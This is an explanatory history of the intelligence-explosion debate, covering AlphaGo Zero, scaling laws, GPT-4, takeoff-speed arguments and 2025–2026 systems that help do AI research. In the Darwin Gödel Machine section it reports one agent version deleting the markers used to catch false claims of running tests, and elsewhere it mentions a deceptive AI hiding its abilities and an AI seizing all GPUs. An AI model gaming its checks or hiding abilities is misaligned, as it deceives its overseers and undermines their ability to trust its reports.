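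In *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, Yudkowsky (2017) wrote that AlphaGo Zero seemed to favour his side of the 2008 debate with Hanson. He argued that Hanson had expected humanity's accumulated knowledge to prevent a single AI from making rapid gains, but DeepMind had discarded centuries of human Go knowledge and its program had improved. Hanson had also expected any one laboratory to depend on parts from many companies, but this design was simple and came from one laboratory. In two years Go programs had gone from losing to professionals to far surpassing them, without any AI improving its own design. Yudkowsky accepted that AlphaGo was not a general AI.

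Hanson replied that computer science already had many simple, general tools that beat people at particular tasks, such as sorting a list or fitting a line to data, and that AlphaGo Zero was a good new one. But people solve most problems with complicated combinations of tools, and he thought an AI able to do most of the work in an economy would need a great many. He therefore saw one more tool as little evidence about whether a single system could outgrow the rest of the world.

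Yudkowsky was right that the program needed no human strategy, but it learned by playing 4.9 million games. A person playing ten games a day would need more than 1,300 years to play that many. The program could do so because a computer can simulate Go perfectly, as it can backgammon. Wu also found that information specific to Go still considerably reduced the computation needed for training.

DeepMind's lead with AlphaGo Zero was short. Within a year and a half, Wu, at the trading firm Jane Street, had published a more efficient program, although Yudkowsky had supposed that Google's chips or DeepMind's expertise kept others from building one. This fits Hanson's picture of ideas spreading. But DeepMind had described AlphaGo Zero in detail, so the case is weaker evidence about how long a laboratory's lead would last if it kept its methods secret.

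But Hanson understated the result by comparing it with sorting. A sorting program does one thing, while DeepMind's algorithm learned three difficult games without being redesigned. Convolutional networks were also replacing separate hand-built methods in many kinds of image recognition. Fewer tools were handling more tasks, although board games remain a tiny part of an economy.

AlphaGo Zero did not improve AI research, and neither man's argument depended on its doing so. The program changed its own weights, but people wrote the search, the network and the training rule. Silver and Hassabis hoped that similar techniques would help science with problems such as protein folding. Scientists took up deep learning quickly, but Bianchini and colleagues found that health science papers using it combined ideas from different fields less often than other papers did. The papers using deep learning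 were cited more on average, with more variation in their citation counts. Bianchini and colleagues concluded that deep learning was not yet an autopilot for research.

### Neural architecture search

Google also automated a small part of AI research. In 2016 Barret Zoph and Quoc Le had one neural network, the controller, design others. It described an image-recognition network layer by layer, choosing details such as the size of the patches and which layers to connect. A computer then built and trained the network and tested it on small pictures in ten categories. The network's accuracy served as the controller's reward, so training made the controller more likely to repeat choices that had led to good designs.

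The search trained 12,800 candidate networks, using up to 800 graphics processors at a time. The best had an error rate of 3.65 percent, 0.09 percentage points lower than the previous best network of similar design, and ran 1.05 times as fast. A second project in 2017 used about 500 processors for four days to search for a small building block, then stacked copies of it into a larger network. The larger network's first guess was right 82.7 percent of the time on ImageNet, 1.2 percentage points better than the best human-designed network.

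Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, presented the work in May 2017 as neural networks designing neural networks, and headlines announced AI that built AI. The headlines were accurate in a limited sense, because choosing an architecture had been skilled work and a machine had now done some of it better than people. By that measure, the work was a clearer case of machines improving machines than AlphaGo Zero was.

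No runaway improvement followed, because a network that recognises pictures can't propose architectures for the next search. Zoph and Le also searched for parts of recurrent networks, which process sequences. Their controller was itself a recurrent network, so they could in principle have used the results to build a better one. But almost all the computing went into training the candidates. Even if the 5 percent gain in speed had applied to every candidate in a second search, the same budget would have tested only about 640 more networks. The first improvement had taken 12,800, so on those figures the loop would have faded at once.

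People had also decided which designs the controller could choose from. In 2019 Liam Li and Ameet Talwalkar found that picking at random from such a set of designs did about as well as a leading search method. Much of the success therefore came from the set people had chosen. Human researchers also cut the computation needed for the search roughly a thousandfold in 2018, by letting candidate designs share weights.

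### Sutton's bitter lesson

In a short essay published in March 2019, *The Bitter Lesson*, Richard Sutton, who had developed the temporal-difference method behind TD-Gammon, argued that over 70 years the most effective methods had been general ones that could use more computation, namely search and learning. He wrote that researchers repeatedly built their own understanding of a problem into their systems. This helped at first and satisfied them, but it later held them back, as computing became cheaper and simpler methods overtook theirs. His examples were chess, Go, speech recognition and vision. He advised building in only the means of discovering things, because he thought the contents of minds were too complex to write down.

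OpenAI estimated in 2018 that the amount of computation used in the largest training runs had grown 300,000-fold between AlexNet and AlphaGo Zero, doubling every 3.4 months. Chips improved much more slowly, so most of the growth came from using more of them for longer.

Rodney Brooks answered within days in *A Better Lesson*. He pointed out that convolutional layers build in a human insight, that an object is the same object wherever it appears in a picture. Networks also needed large collections of examples that people had labelled. In his view, researchers still relied on their own ingenuity but now applied it to designing the network instead of the program. He added that chips were improving more slowly than before, and that systems needing huge amounts of computing would be too costly for many uses.

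KataGo partly supports both positions. It learned by the general method Sutton recommended, and human ideas, some specific to Go, cut the computation it needed by a factor of 50. The positions differ mainly in the period they cover. Built-in knowledge can save a researcher a lot of computation now and still be less effective than a general method run on the computers available ten years later.

Sutton's lesson can be used to argue both for and against an intelligence explosion, although he wasn't writing about one. If simple methods are enough, a machine could become capable without rediscovering centuries of human expertise. But if the gains come mainly from computing power, automated researchers with a fixed stock of computers would soon run short of it, and further self-improvement would have to wait for new chips.

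### Chollet's case against an explosion

François Chollet, a Google researcher who wrote a widely used deep-learning library, rejected the idea in November 2017 in *The implausibility of intelligence explosion*. He argued first that intelligence is always specialised. He cited the "no free lunch" theorem, a mathematical result that no problem-solving method beats any other on average across all possible problems. He added that a human brain is suited to human life and would probably not survive long in an octopus's body.

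He next argued that a mind's abilities depend on its surroundings. People with exceptional IQs rarely achieve exceptional things, and most of what anyone can do comes from tools, language and other people. No individual has ever designed an intelligence greater than their own. Civilisation as a whole might design one, but then the self-improving system is civilisation, and a single clever machine would be only one more contributor to it.

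Finally, that larger loop already exists and hasn't exploded. Science produces tools that help scientists, and the number of scientists has grown exponentially, yet Chollet judged progress to be roughly linear. Each advance makes the next one harder, and researchers in larger communities spend more effort keeping up with one another's work.

Yudkowsky published a reply in December. He noted that the theorem averages over every conceivable world, and that most of these have no regularities at all. In the actual world, human brains outperform chimpanzee brains at an enormous range of tasks that neither evolved to do. He also disputed the claim about surroundings, since a chimpanzee raised among people does not learn to do science. These are good answers to Chollet's first two arguments, but they show only that a far more capable mind is possible.

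The argument from science is harder to dismiss, because it concerns how much progress additional research effort produces. In the feedback model, exponential growth in researchers with only linear progress would mean a very low r. But that conclusion depends on how one measures progress, as it does with Elo ratings in chess, and there is no agreed scale for the importance of discoveries. Yudkowsky's objection to the Engelbart example also applies here, since science has improved researchers' tools but not their brains. If researchers were programs that could be copied and became more capable with each discovery, research effort would grow with progress in a way that the number of scientists never has. Whether it would grow fast enough for an intelligence explosion still depends on how quickly the problems get harder, and the history of science supports Chollet's caution on that point.

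## Language models and scaling, 2017–2024

In 2017, a team at Google published a new design for neural networks that process text. By 2023, a language model built on it could pass a simulated bar exam and write short computer programs, although its makers had trained it mainly to predict the next word. Earlier writers had imagined an intelligence explosion as one program rewriting its own code. The model's success led many to picture large companies spending more and more on training instead, with AI gradually taking over the research.

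### Predicting the next word

A language model gives a probability to every word that could come next in a text. IBM's speech group had estimated such probabilities by counting words. Modern models calculate them with a neural network, which can use hundreds or thousands of earlier words. These models work with tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

During training, the network predicts each token in a human-written passage from the ones before it. Its error, called the loss, is −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that came next. A probability of 5 percent gives a loss of 3.0, 50 percent gives 0.69, and 100 percent gives 0. Backpropagation then adjusts the weights to lower the loss. Nobody has to label the text, because the next token is the right answer, whereas thousands of people had to label the photographs in ImageNet.

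Predicting the next token can require many kinds of knowledge, such as geography to complete "The capital of Peru is" and arithmetic to complete "17 + 25 =". The model writes by picking a likely token, adding it to the text and repeating the process.

### The transformer

Most earlier networks for language were recurrent, meaning they processed a sentence one word at a time and carried a running summary forward. Graphics processors do many calculations at once, so working through words in order wasted much of their power. Information from the start of a long sentence could also be lost over the many steps. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer, a design that replaced the running summary with attention, which lets each word draw information directly from other words.

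Each layer of a transformer calculates three lists of numbers for every word: a query, a key and a value. Matching one word's query against another word's key determines how much of the second word's value the first one receives. In symbols:

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) · V

Q, K and V contain the queries, keys and values of all the words, and d is the length of each query. The softmax function raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by the sum of the results, which gives positive weights that add up to 1.

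Suppose the text so far is "The dog drank the water because it was", and the query for "it" is (2, 0, 1, 0). To keep the example short, the table includes only three of the earlier words.

| Earlier word | Key | Query times key | Divided by √4 | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog | (2, 1, 0, 0) | 4 | 2 | 67% |
| water | (1, 0, 0, 1) | 2 | 1 | 24% |
| drank | (0, 1, 0, 1) | 0 | 0 | 9% |

The network adds up the three values in these proportions, so the new numbers for "it" come mostly from "dog". Later layers can use them to make "thirsty" a more probable next word. But the sentence could also continue with "cold", in which case "it" is the water. Each layer therefore runs several attention steps in parallel (eight in Vaswani and colleagues' network), and another step might give "water" the largest weight. In one of their examples, several steps linked "making" to the distant words "more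 difficult", which complete its meaning.

A model that predicts the next word must not have access to that word, so the network gives every later word a weight of zero. It can then train on all the positions in a passage at once.

The first transformers translated between languages. The smaller of two versions translated English into German better than the best earlier system and took about a twenty-third as much computation to train. Human researchers developed the transformer, as they had most earlier advances in AI, but it let later researchers turn additional computing power into better models more easily.

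### The scaling law of 2020 and its correction

How much better became a measurable question. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained many transformers of different sizes and found that the loss fell along a smooth curve as training compute, C, increased:

L = (C₀ / C)^0.05

C₀ is a constant. Ten times the compute multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.05), or about 0.89. The table starts from a loss of 3.0, and its last column converts each loss into the typical probability the model gives to the right token.

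| Compute | Loss | Typical probability of the right token |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.00 | 5% |
| 10 | 2.67 | 7% |
| 100 | 2.38 | 9% |
| 1,000 | 2.12 | 12% |
| 1,000,000 | 1.50 | 22% |

Halving the loss takes about a million times as much compute. Kaplan and colleagues acknowledged these diminishing returns but found that some of the trends held over more than seven orders of magnitude, and that the exact shape of the network made little difference. A company could therefore buy a predictable improvement without waiting for a new idea. *Scaling Laws* also warns that a smooth fall in the loss might hide sudden changes in what a model can do.

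The curve can't continue forever, because nobody can predict human writing perfectly. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats scaling laws as local fits to experiments, with slopes that can differ between settings. Scaling laws also don't measure r, the returns to research, because they give the effect of more compute on a fixed method, while r depends on how hard it is to find better methods.

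Kaplan and colleagues advised using most of any extra compute to make the model larger. With ten times the compute, a developer should make the model about five times larger and train it on only about twice as much text. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models and concluded that model size and text should grow equally, by about 3.2 times each for the same increase in compute. Developers gradually reduce the size of the adjustments to a model's weights during training, and Kaplan's team had used the same schedule of reductions for long and short runs, which made training on less text look worse than it was.

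Hoffmann and colleagues tested their conclusion by comparing two models trained with about the same compute. Gopher had 280 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) and was trained on 300 billion tokens. Their own model, Chinchilla, had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla did better on a wide range of tests and took less compute to run. Its ratio of 20 tokens per parameter became a rule of thumb. According to *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), other researchers have reproduced the finding that model size and training data should grow at roughly the same rate, though the best ratio varies with the quality of the text. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that developers now often go well past 20 to get a small model that takes little compute to use.

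The correction showed that scaling depended on human insight as well as on buying more chips. Researchers had produced a better model, a quarter of the size, by using the same amount of computation differently. The correction also made training text, nearly all of it written by people, more important.

### GPT-3 and GPT-4

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown et al., 2020) introduced OpenAI's GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters, ten times as many as any earlier model of its type. Before GPT-3, developers usually had to retrain a language model on thousands of examples of each new task. GPT-3 could often attempt a task from an instruction or a few examples in the prompt, without any change to its weights. If a user typed three English words with their French translations and then a fourth English word, the most probable continuation was the fourth word's French translation.

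On one set of trivia questions, GPT-3 answered 64.3 percent correctly when given only an instruction, 68.0 percent when given one example and 71.2 percent when given several. The last score matched or beat those of the best specially trained systems that also answered without looking anything up. GPT-3 could also do three-digit arithmetic and write news articles that people had difficulty telling from human ones. It still did poorly on some tests of reading comprehension and of judging whether one sentence follows from another. Brown and colleagues left open whether GPT-3 learned a new task from the examples or recognised one it had met in training. Either way, one network now handled dozens of tasks, whereas DeepMind had trained a new network for each game.

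GPT-4 followed in March 2023. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) compares it with GPT-3.5, the model before it.

| Test | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated bar exam, out of 400 | 213 (about 10th percentile) | 298 (about 90th percentile) |
| Multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects | 70.0% | 86.4% |
| Short programs in the language Python | 48.1% | 67.0% |
| Hard programming puzzles | 0 of 45 | 3 of 45 |
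| Rating in programming contests | 260 (below 5th percentile) | 392 (below 5th percentile) |

GPT-4's widely reported percentile on the bar exam was probably too high. *A Llama walks into the 'Bar'* (2025) cites a reanalysis by Martinez, who put GPT-4 at the 68th percentile of July test-takers and the 45th percentile of qualified lawyers. On the written parts alone, it was at the 15th percentile of those lawyers.

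OpenAI accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the compute. It also predicted the score on most of a set of short Python problems. Other abilities were harder to predict. On one reasoning test, larger models had done worse than smaller ones until GPT-4 reversed the trend.

GPT-4 came much closer to general human ability than any previous program. Programmers were already using Codex, an earlier OpenAI model, to help write code, and GPT-4 could also save AI researchers some time. But OpenAI acknowledged that GPT-4 made reasoning errors, invented facts and did not learn from experience, and the programming results suggest that it was far from being able to do the research itself.

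### From a self-rewriting program to a training budget

Yudkowsky's seed AI was supposed to understand and revise its own code. A transformer's code is fairly short, and most of what the model can do depends on billions of weights that nobody knows how to read. The usual way to get a much better model was to train a new one, which took months and, for the largest models, tens of millions of dollars or more.

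In *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020), the essayist Gwern Branwen argued that GPT-3's new abilities came from making an existing design larger, and that still larger networks would probably acquire more. If so, reaching human-level AI depended on budgets and chip supply, and might happen sooner than most researchers thought. In the same year Ajeya Cotra, of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, revived Moravec's comparison with the brain. She estimated the compute needed to train a comparable network, where Moravec had estimated only the speed needed to run one, and arrived at a median date of about 2050.

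An explosion within days is also harder to imagine when each advance depends on a training run. *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2*, written soon after GPT-4 appeared, supposes that an AI seizes every high-end graphics processor in the world. There were then fewer than a million, which together could do about 10²⁶ operations a day. The essay estimates that training a human-level AI takes between 10²⁴ and 10²⁶ operations, and that each further level takes ten times as many as the one before. At the higher figure, one step beyond human level would take ten days. At the lower figure, the first two steps would take just over a day in total, and the third another ten days.

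The calculation assumes that the AI finds no large improvement in training methods. A hundredfold gain in efficiency would cut ten days to less than three hours. The essay argues that a vastly better design is unlikely to be easy to find, because evolution and human engineers arrived at similar kinds of network. That is a reason to doubt such a gain, though Chinchilla had recently shown that even expert teams could be wasting much of their compute. The argument also does not rule out an explosion over months, which would still count as a fast takeoff.

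### Christiano and Yudkowsky on takeoff

Paul Christiano, then a researcher at OpenAI, made the main case for a gradual takeoff in a 2018 essay, *Takeoff speeds*. He and Yudkowsky argued about it at length in 2021. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* summarises the exchange and quotes much of it.

Christiano proposed distinguishing slow from fast takeoff by whether world output doubles over some complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. He expected that it would, and gave fast takeoff about a one in three chance. World output now doubles about every 25 years, so even his "slow" takeoff would be far faster than any economic growth in history.

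He reasoned that people can usually build a slightly worse version of an invention a little earlier, and that a slightly worse version of something very valuable is still valuable. Companies would therefore build and sell AI systems that were mediocre at research before anyone had excellent ones. By the time an excellent one arrived, weaker systems would already have sped up research and the economy.

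Yudkowsky answered with the case he had used against Hanson, the sudden jump in ability from chimpanzees to people. Christiano replied that evolution had not been selecting chimpanzees for technology, which left easy improvements unused. AI companies look for such improvements because they can sell them. This seems a good reason to give the analogy less weight, but it is a weaker reason if companies don't know which abilities are within reach. GPT-3's developers had not known in advance how large a model would have to be before it became useful.

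They also disagreed about feedback. Yudkowsky still held that self-improvement either fizzles out or explodes, and like Turing he compared it to a nuclear pile. If each generation of neutrons is 0.999 times as large as the last, the reaction dies out, while a factor of 1.001 makes it grow without limit. But after 1,000 generations the first pile still has 37 percent of its neutrons, and the second has only 2.7 times its original number. The gap becomes huge because a pile goes through a great many generations every second. If each generation of AI needs a three-month training run, 1,000 generations take 250 years. The comparison works only if AI can greatly shorten its own generations, or if the factor rises well above 1.

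Christiano's view also depends on AI being useful when it can do only part of the research. The summary supports this with the example of a laboratory where interns do much of the work but still need a professor for the hardest problems. Yudkowsky had a different reason to doubt that economic statistics would provide a warning. Regulators might keep AI out of cars and hospitals, and a deceptive AI might hide its abilities, so the statistics could stay flat until very late.

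GPT-3 became a test case that each side could cite in its favor. One commenter pointed out that the GPT models had roughly continued an existing trend on an old benchmark for predicting text. Branwen replied that nobody could have told from the benchmark which score would make a model useful. Christiano offered to predict jobs, revenue or any other measure Yudkowsky chose. OpenAI's later experience with GPT-4 fits both views, since the company predicted the model's loss accurately but predicted some of its abilities poorly. Gradual progress helps people prepare only if they know at what point dangerous abilities will appear.

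### Davidson's model and Aschenbrenner's extrapolation

Tom Davidson, also at Open Philanthropy, turned the gradual picture into a model in 2023. Its main quantity is effective compute, the number of operations in a training run multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. In the model, as effective compute grows, AI can do a larger share of cognitive tasks, including the design of chips and algorithms. This speeds up progress in both, and the profits attract more investment.

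Davidson guessed that AI able to do all cognitive tasks would need about 10,000 times as much effective compute as AI able to do a fifth of them. If effective compute grew tenfold each year, that increase would take four years. His median estimate was about three years, and he gave a 25 percent chance that it would take less than one. He called this period the takeoff, although takeoff in the usual sense begins roughly when it ends. He thought superintelligence would probably follow within a year.

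The model replaced Good's single ultraintelligent machine with partial automation that rises year by year. People could therefore check its prediction early by watching how much research AI systems were doing. Its results depend heavily on how much compute human-level AI requires, and plausible estimates differ by many orders of magnitude.

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published a forecast in a series of essays called *Situational Awareness*. He compared GPT-2, from 2019, to a preschool child and GPT-4 to a clever high-school student. Effective compute had grown roughly 100,000-fold between the two models, and he expected about as much growth again by the end of 2027. He thought it "strikingly plausible" that models could then do the work of an AI researcher. He argued that companies could run the equivalent of 100 million such researchers and make a decade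 of algorithmic progress in a year or less.

The trend in effective compute was real, but it can't be converted into school years. GPT-4 scored at about the 99th percentile in one verbal exam and below the 5th in programming contests, so no single age describes its abilities. The tenfold speedup requires only a small λ in the feedback model. If a laboratory went from 1,000 researchers to 100 million automated ones, research effort would grow 100,000-fold, and a λ of 0.2 would be enough to make progress ten times faster at first. Whether progress would stay that fast long enough to produce a decade's worth of discoveries depends on r. Aschenbrenner recognised that the automated researchers would have to share a limited supply of chips for experiments, but argued that they would choose their experiments better than people do.

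### Hinton and Bengio change their minds

Some of the people who had built deep learning also moved closer to Good's view. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in May 2023 to speak freely about the dangers of AI. He told *The New York Times* that he no longer thought machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away or more. He changed his mind partly because copies of a network can each learn from different data and pool what they learn by sharing changes to their weights, whereas people can pass on what they know only slowly, through speech and writing.

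Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Yann LeCun, told the US Senate in July 2023 that human-level AI, once thought to be decades or centuries away, might arrive within years or decades. LeCun disagreed with both and argued that models trained to predict text did not understand the physical world. Hinton and Bengio had studied neural networks since the 1980s, so their surprise is good evidence that the models' abilities had grown faster than specialists expected. But they were reacting to what the models could do, and neither had seen a model improve its successor.

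### Scoring the Hanson–Yudkowsky debate

By 2023 events had settled some of the questions that Hanson and Yudkowsky had argued about since 2008. A contributor to an online forum reread the debate and its sequels, about 700 pages, and asked whether Hanson's readers or Yudkowsky's would have been less surprised by the 15 years that followed.

| Question | Better prediction, in the reviewer's view | Reason |
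|---|---|---|
| Was Cyc promising? | Yudkowsky | The best systems made no use of its hand-written knowledge |
| Would AI arrive before copies of human brains? | Yudkowsky, slightly | AI had advanced much further, but both men had been very unsure |
| Could AI systems share what they had learned? | Hanson | Developers routinely reuse parts of trained networks |
| Would better algorithms spread between systems? | Hanson | An improvement to transformers helps with text, speech and images |
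| How important was compute? | Hanson | Most progress since AlexNet had needed far more of it |
| Did AI need knowledge accumulated by people? | Unclear | AlphaGo Zero did not, but GPT-4 trained on a vast amount of human writing |
| Would a few insights be enough? | Unclear | Progress came through many small improvements, to a simple design |

The reviewer concluded that Hanson had probably done a little better, though the result ranges from a tie to a clear win for Hanson depending on how the questions are weighted. The question of compute counted heavily against Yudkowsky, who had guessed in 2008 that an ordinary desktop computer of the day could run a mind as clever as a person's.

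Commenters challenged several of these scores. On sharing, one pointed out that companies mostly train each new model from scratch and throw the old one away, which is closer to what Yudkowsky expected. Averaging networks' weights generally works only if the networks started from the same partly trained network. On compute, another thought that researchers given the transformer paper in 2008, without modern chips, would still have got a long way. Others noted that a laptop can run a small language model once it is trained. The reply was that such models were much weaker than GPT-4, and that a human-level mind must also be able to learn.

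Another objection concerned Hanson's admiration for Cyc, whose knowledge people entered fact by fact. If AI needed knowledge built up that way, one simple network trained on raw text should not have worked as well as GPT-3 did. Each of the two men seems to have been half right. Language models did need an enormous amount of human knowledge, as Hanson expected, but they acquired it through a general learning method instead of manual entry.

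One commenter doubted the exercise, arguing that predictions people still dispute after 15 years were probably never clear enough to test. The reviewer partly agreed, and had found it painful to extract definite forecasts from so many pages. None of the seven questions addressed the debate's central disagreement, whether an AI that does AI research can pull far ahead of everyone else. That remained untested in 2023, because people still did nearly all AI research.

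## AI systems that do AI research, 2025–2026

GPT-4 could write short programs, but it could not take a research project from an idea to a result. During 2025 and 2026, AI companies trained language models to handle longer tasks, gave them tools and used them to help develop the next generation of models. In November 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, estimated that one of these companies, Anthropic, was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and attributed most of the speed-up to AI.

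### Training on tasks that a computer can check

Predicting human text teaches a model to write as people do, including their mistakes. From 2024 developers added a stage of reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a computer can check, such as a sum with a known result or a program that has to pass a set of tests. The model attempts the same problem several times, writing out its reasoning each time. A checker gives each attempt a reward R, which is 1 for success and 0 for failure. In a common version of the method, every weight then changes in proportion to

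(R − average R) · g

Here g measures how strongly the probability of that attempt depends on the weight. Suppose two of eight attempts succeed, for an average reward of 0.25. Each success then has a factor of 0.75 and each failure a factor of −0.25, so training makes the reasoning in the two successes more likely. If all eight succeed or all eight fail, every factor is zero and the model learns nothing, so developers need problems that it solves only some of the time. AlphaGo's developers had improved its policy network in a similar way, using the result of each game as the reward.

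The model succeeds more often when it breaks a problem into steps or catches its own errors, so training reinforces those habits without anyone having to show it how to reason. In October 2025, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl reported in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* that developers of all the major general-purpose models now used this kind of training. Since the start of that year, the best score on FrontierMath, a set of problems that take experts hours or days, had risen from about 10 to 25 percent. The gains came largely without bigger training runs and were most striking where a computer could easily verify the answer.

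Tools turned these models into agents. An ordinary program runs the commands a model writes and adds the results to the model's input. A model that has to speed up a training program can read the code, change a line, run it, fix any errors and time the new version. Developers can also use the final time as a score to reinforce the whole sequence of actions. Much of the engineering in AI research can be scored automatically like this, but no program can check whether a research question is worth studying.

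### AlphaEvolve

In May 2025 Google DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve, which uses language models to improve programs that a computer can score. One of its first jobs concerned the system that assigns work to machines in Google's data centres. A machine with free memory but no free processors can't take another job, so the memory goes to waste. Engineers gave AlphaEvolve a short function that rates how well a job fits a machine, and a simulator that replays past workloads and measures the waste. One cycle runs as follows:

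1. AlphaEvolve picks a version of the function from its store, along with a few others that have scored well.
2. It puts their code and scores into a prompt and asks a language model for a change. The model might propose a lower rating for any machine whose processors the job would fill while most of its memory stayed idle.
3. AlphaEvolve makes the change and runs the new version in the simulator.
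4. It stores the new version with its score. Good versions are more likely to appear in later prompts.

The language models were two of Google's Gemini models, a fast one that made many suggestions and a stronger one that made fewer, better ones. The function this process produced recovers an average of 0.7 percent of Google's worldwide computing capacity.

AlphaEvolve also found a better way to divide up the large matrix multiplications in Gemini's training. The improved routine ran 23 percent faster on average, which cut Gemini's total training time by 1 percent. Google said this kind of tuning had taken its engineers months and now took days. In another test, AlphaEvolve sped up a routine for calculating attention in transformers by up to 32.5 percent.

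The saving in training time is a small but literal case of recursive self-improvement, since Gemini models shortened the training of Gemini models. It cuts a 100-day run by one day, and halving the run would take 69 successive reductions of 1%. DeepMind's researchers called the gains moderate and said that each cycle of improvement took months. The feedback was still more direct than in neural architecture search, because a better Gemini can propose better code.

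AlphaEvolve also avoided the fault that let one of EURISKO's heuristics inflate its own rating, because the data-centre functions had no access to the simulator that scored them. But people had to build the simulator and decide what it should measure, and most research problems have no such simulator.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Also in May 2025, Jenny Zhang, Jeff Clune and colleagues at the University of British Columbia and the company Sakana AI published the Darwin Gödel Machine, a program that changes its own code. Schmidhuber's Gödel machine had to prove that a change would help before making it, but the Darwin Gödel Machine tests its changes instead.

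The system starts as a simple coding agent, made of a language model and some Python code that supplies its tools and instructions. The agent studies a record of its own failures, proposes an improvement and edits its Python code. The new version then attempts a set of programming problems. The system archives every version that still works, even mediocre ones, because their descendants may outperform those of the current best version.

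After 80 rounds, the best agent fixed 50 percent of a sample of real software faults, compared with 20 percent for the original. On a second set of problems, in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2 to 30.7 percent. Useful changes included better tools for editing files and generating several solutions, then choosing among them.

A better programmer should also be better at reprogramming itself, so this loop improves a skill that it uses. But the agent improved only the code around the language model, which stayed the same throughout, so the gains could not continue indefinitely if the model itself was the limit. When the researchers asked the agent to stop falsely claiming to have run tests, one version cheated by removing the markers they used to detect false claims, and got a perfect score.

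### METR's time horizons

Benchmark scores are hard to compare across years because models soon get nearly everything right and researchers have to write a harder test. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* describes how METR got around this. METR combined three sets of tasks, ranging from steps that take a software developer a few seconds to research problems on which experts make progress in eight hours, and rated each task's difficulty by how long it takes a skilled person. A model's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time.

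METR finds the horizon by fitting a curve to the model's successes and failures. One way to write it is

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

where p is the chance of success, t is the time a person needs, h is the horizon and k sets how steeply the chance falls. With a horizon of two hours and k = 1, the model completes 80 percent of half-hour tasks and 20 percent of eight-hour ones.

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon |
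|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Tested in March 2026 | At least 16 hours |

The first four values come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* of January 2026. A correction in March lowered its figures for recent models by up to 20 percent. Models have reached 16 hours, or two days of human work, but METR calls results above that length unreliable because it has too few tasks that long.

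METR had earlier estimated that time horizons doubled about every seven months, or grew roughly threefold a year. In January 2026 it put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days. *METR Time Horizons*, an online analysis of the same update, gives a slower rate of about tenfold a year, or a doubling every 110 days. It also suggests that growth will slow once reinforcement learning takes up a large part of companies' spending on compute.

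A model with a long horizon may still save its users little time. METR (2025) ran a randomised trial in which experienced developers worked on their own open-source software, sometimes with early-2025 AI tools and sometimes without AI. The developers took 19 percent longer with AI but believed it had made them faster. The tools have improved greatly since then, but the trial is a reason to distrust people's own estimates of how much AI helps them.

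### What the companies measure

The table shows figures that Anthropic and OpenAI have published on their use of AI in research. The first two come from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), the third from its September post on measuring the pace of AI development, and the last from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026).

| Measure | What it counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Share of merged code | Code accepted into Anthropic's software that its model Claude wrote | Low single digits before February 2025, over 80% in May 2026 |
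| Volume of merged code | Code that Anthropic's contributors merge per day | 8 times the 2021–2024 level in the second quarter of 2026 |
| R&D Automation Index | Share of Anthropic's AI research and development that Claude "leads", under human supervision | Under 1% in February 2026, 26% in August |
| Research intern | A system that does well-defined research tasks that take a skilled person a few days, under human direction | Reached by September 2026, according to OpenAI |

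An eightfold increase in code raises research output by less than eightfold, because researchers also read, think and wait for experiments. METR researcher Kwa (2026) argues that coding agents alone must still have more than doubled what an Anthropic researcher gets done. A standard economic formula can give such a result. If code and everything else matter equally, and only the code grows eightfold, output grows by the square root of eight, or about 2.8 times. The estimate assumes that AI-written code is, line for line, as good and as concise as code from before 2025. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with his conclusion.

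The index of work that Claude "leads" comes closer to measuring research, though Anthropic used its own models to rate the work. If Claude instantly did the 26 percent of the work it leads and people did the rest at their old pace, projects would finish only about 1.35 times as fast. The true effect could be larger, since people also use Claude for work they lead themselves. It could be smaller if the tasks Claude leads were not the ones delaying projects.

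OpenAI's definition leaves the choice of research priorities to people. People also had to step in during more than half of the agents' successful tasks of four to eight hours, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (September 2026). The Indian Express reports that OpenAI aims to have, by March 2028, an AI system that can advance deep learning research.

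All these figures show AI systems doing more of the work of improving AI systems, but none measures whether the systems are improving faster as a result. Anthropic also relied on a staff survey in a February 2026 risk report. METR (2026) judged that the survey provided little evidence because of its small sample, its wording and people's poor record at estimating their own speed.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

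From 12 August to 29 October 2026, a METR team equal to about two and a half full-time people examined Anthropic's internal records on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. The team also interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees. It published its report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), on 5 November.

METR's main conclusion is that Anthropic was probably improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR was highly uncertain about this figure and would not be surprised if the true one were 1.3 or 3. Brinsa (2026) notes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the team was not unanimous. The team worked from documents and interviews and did not try the unreleased models.

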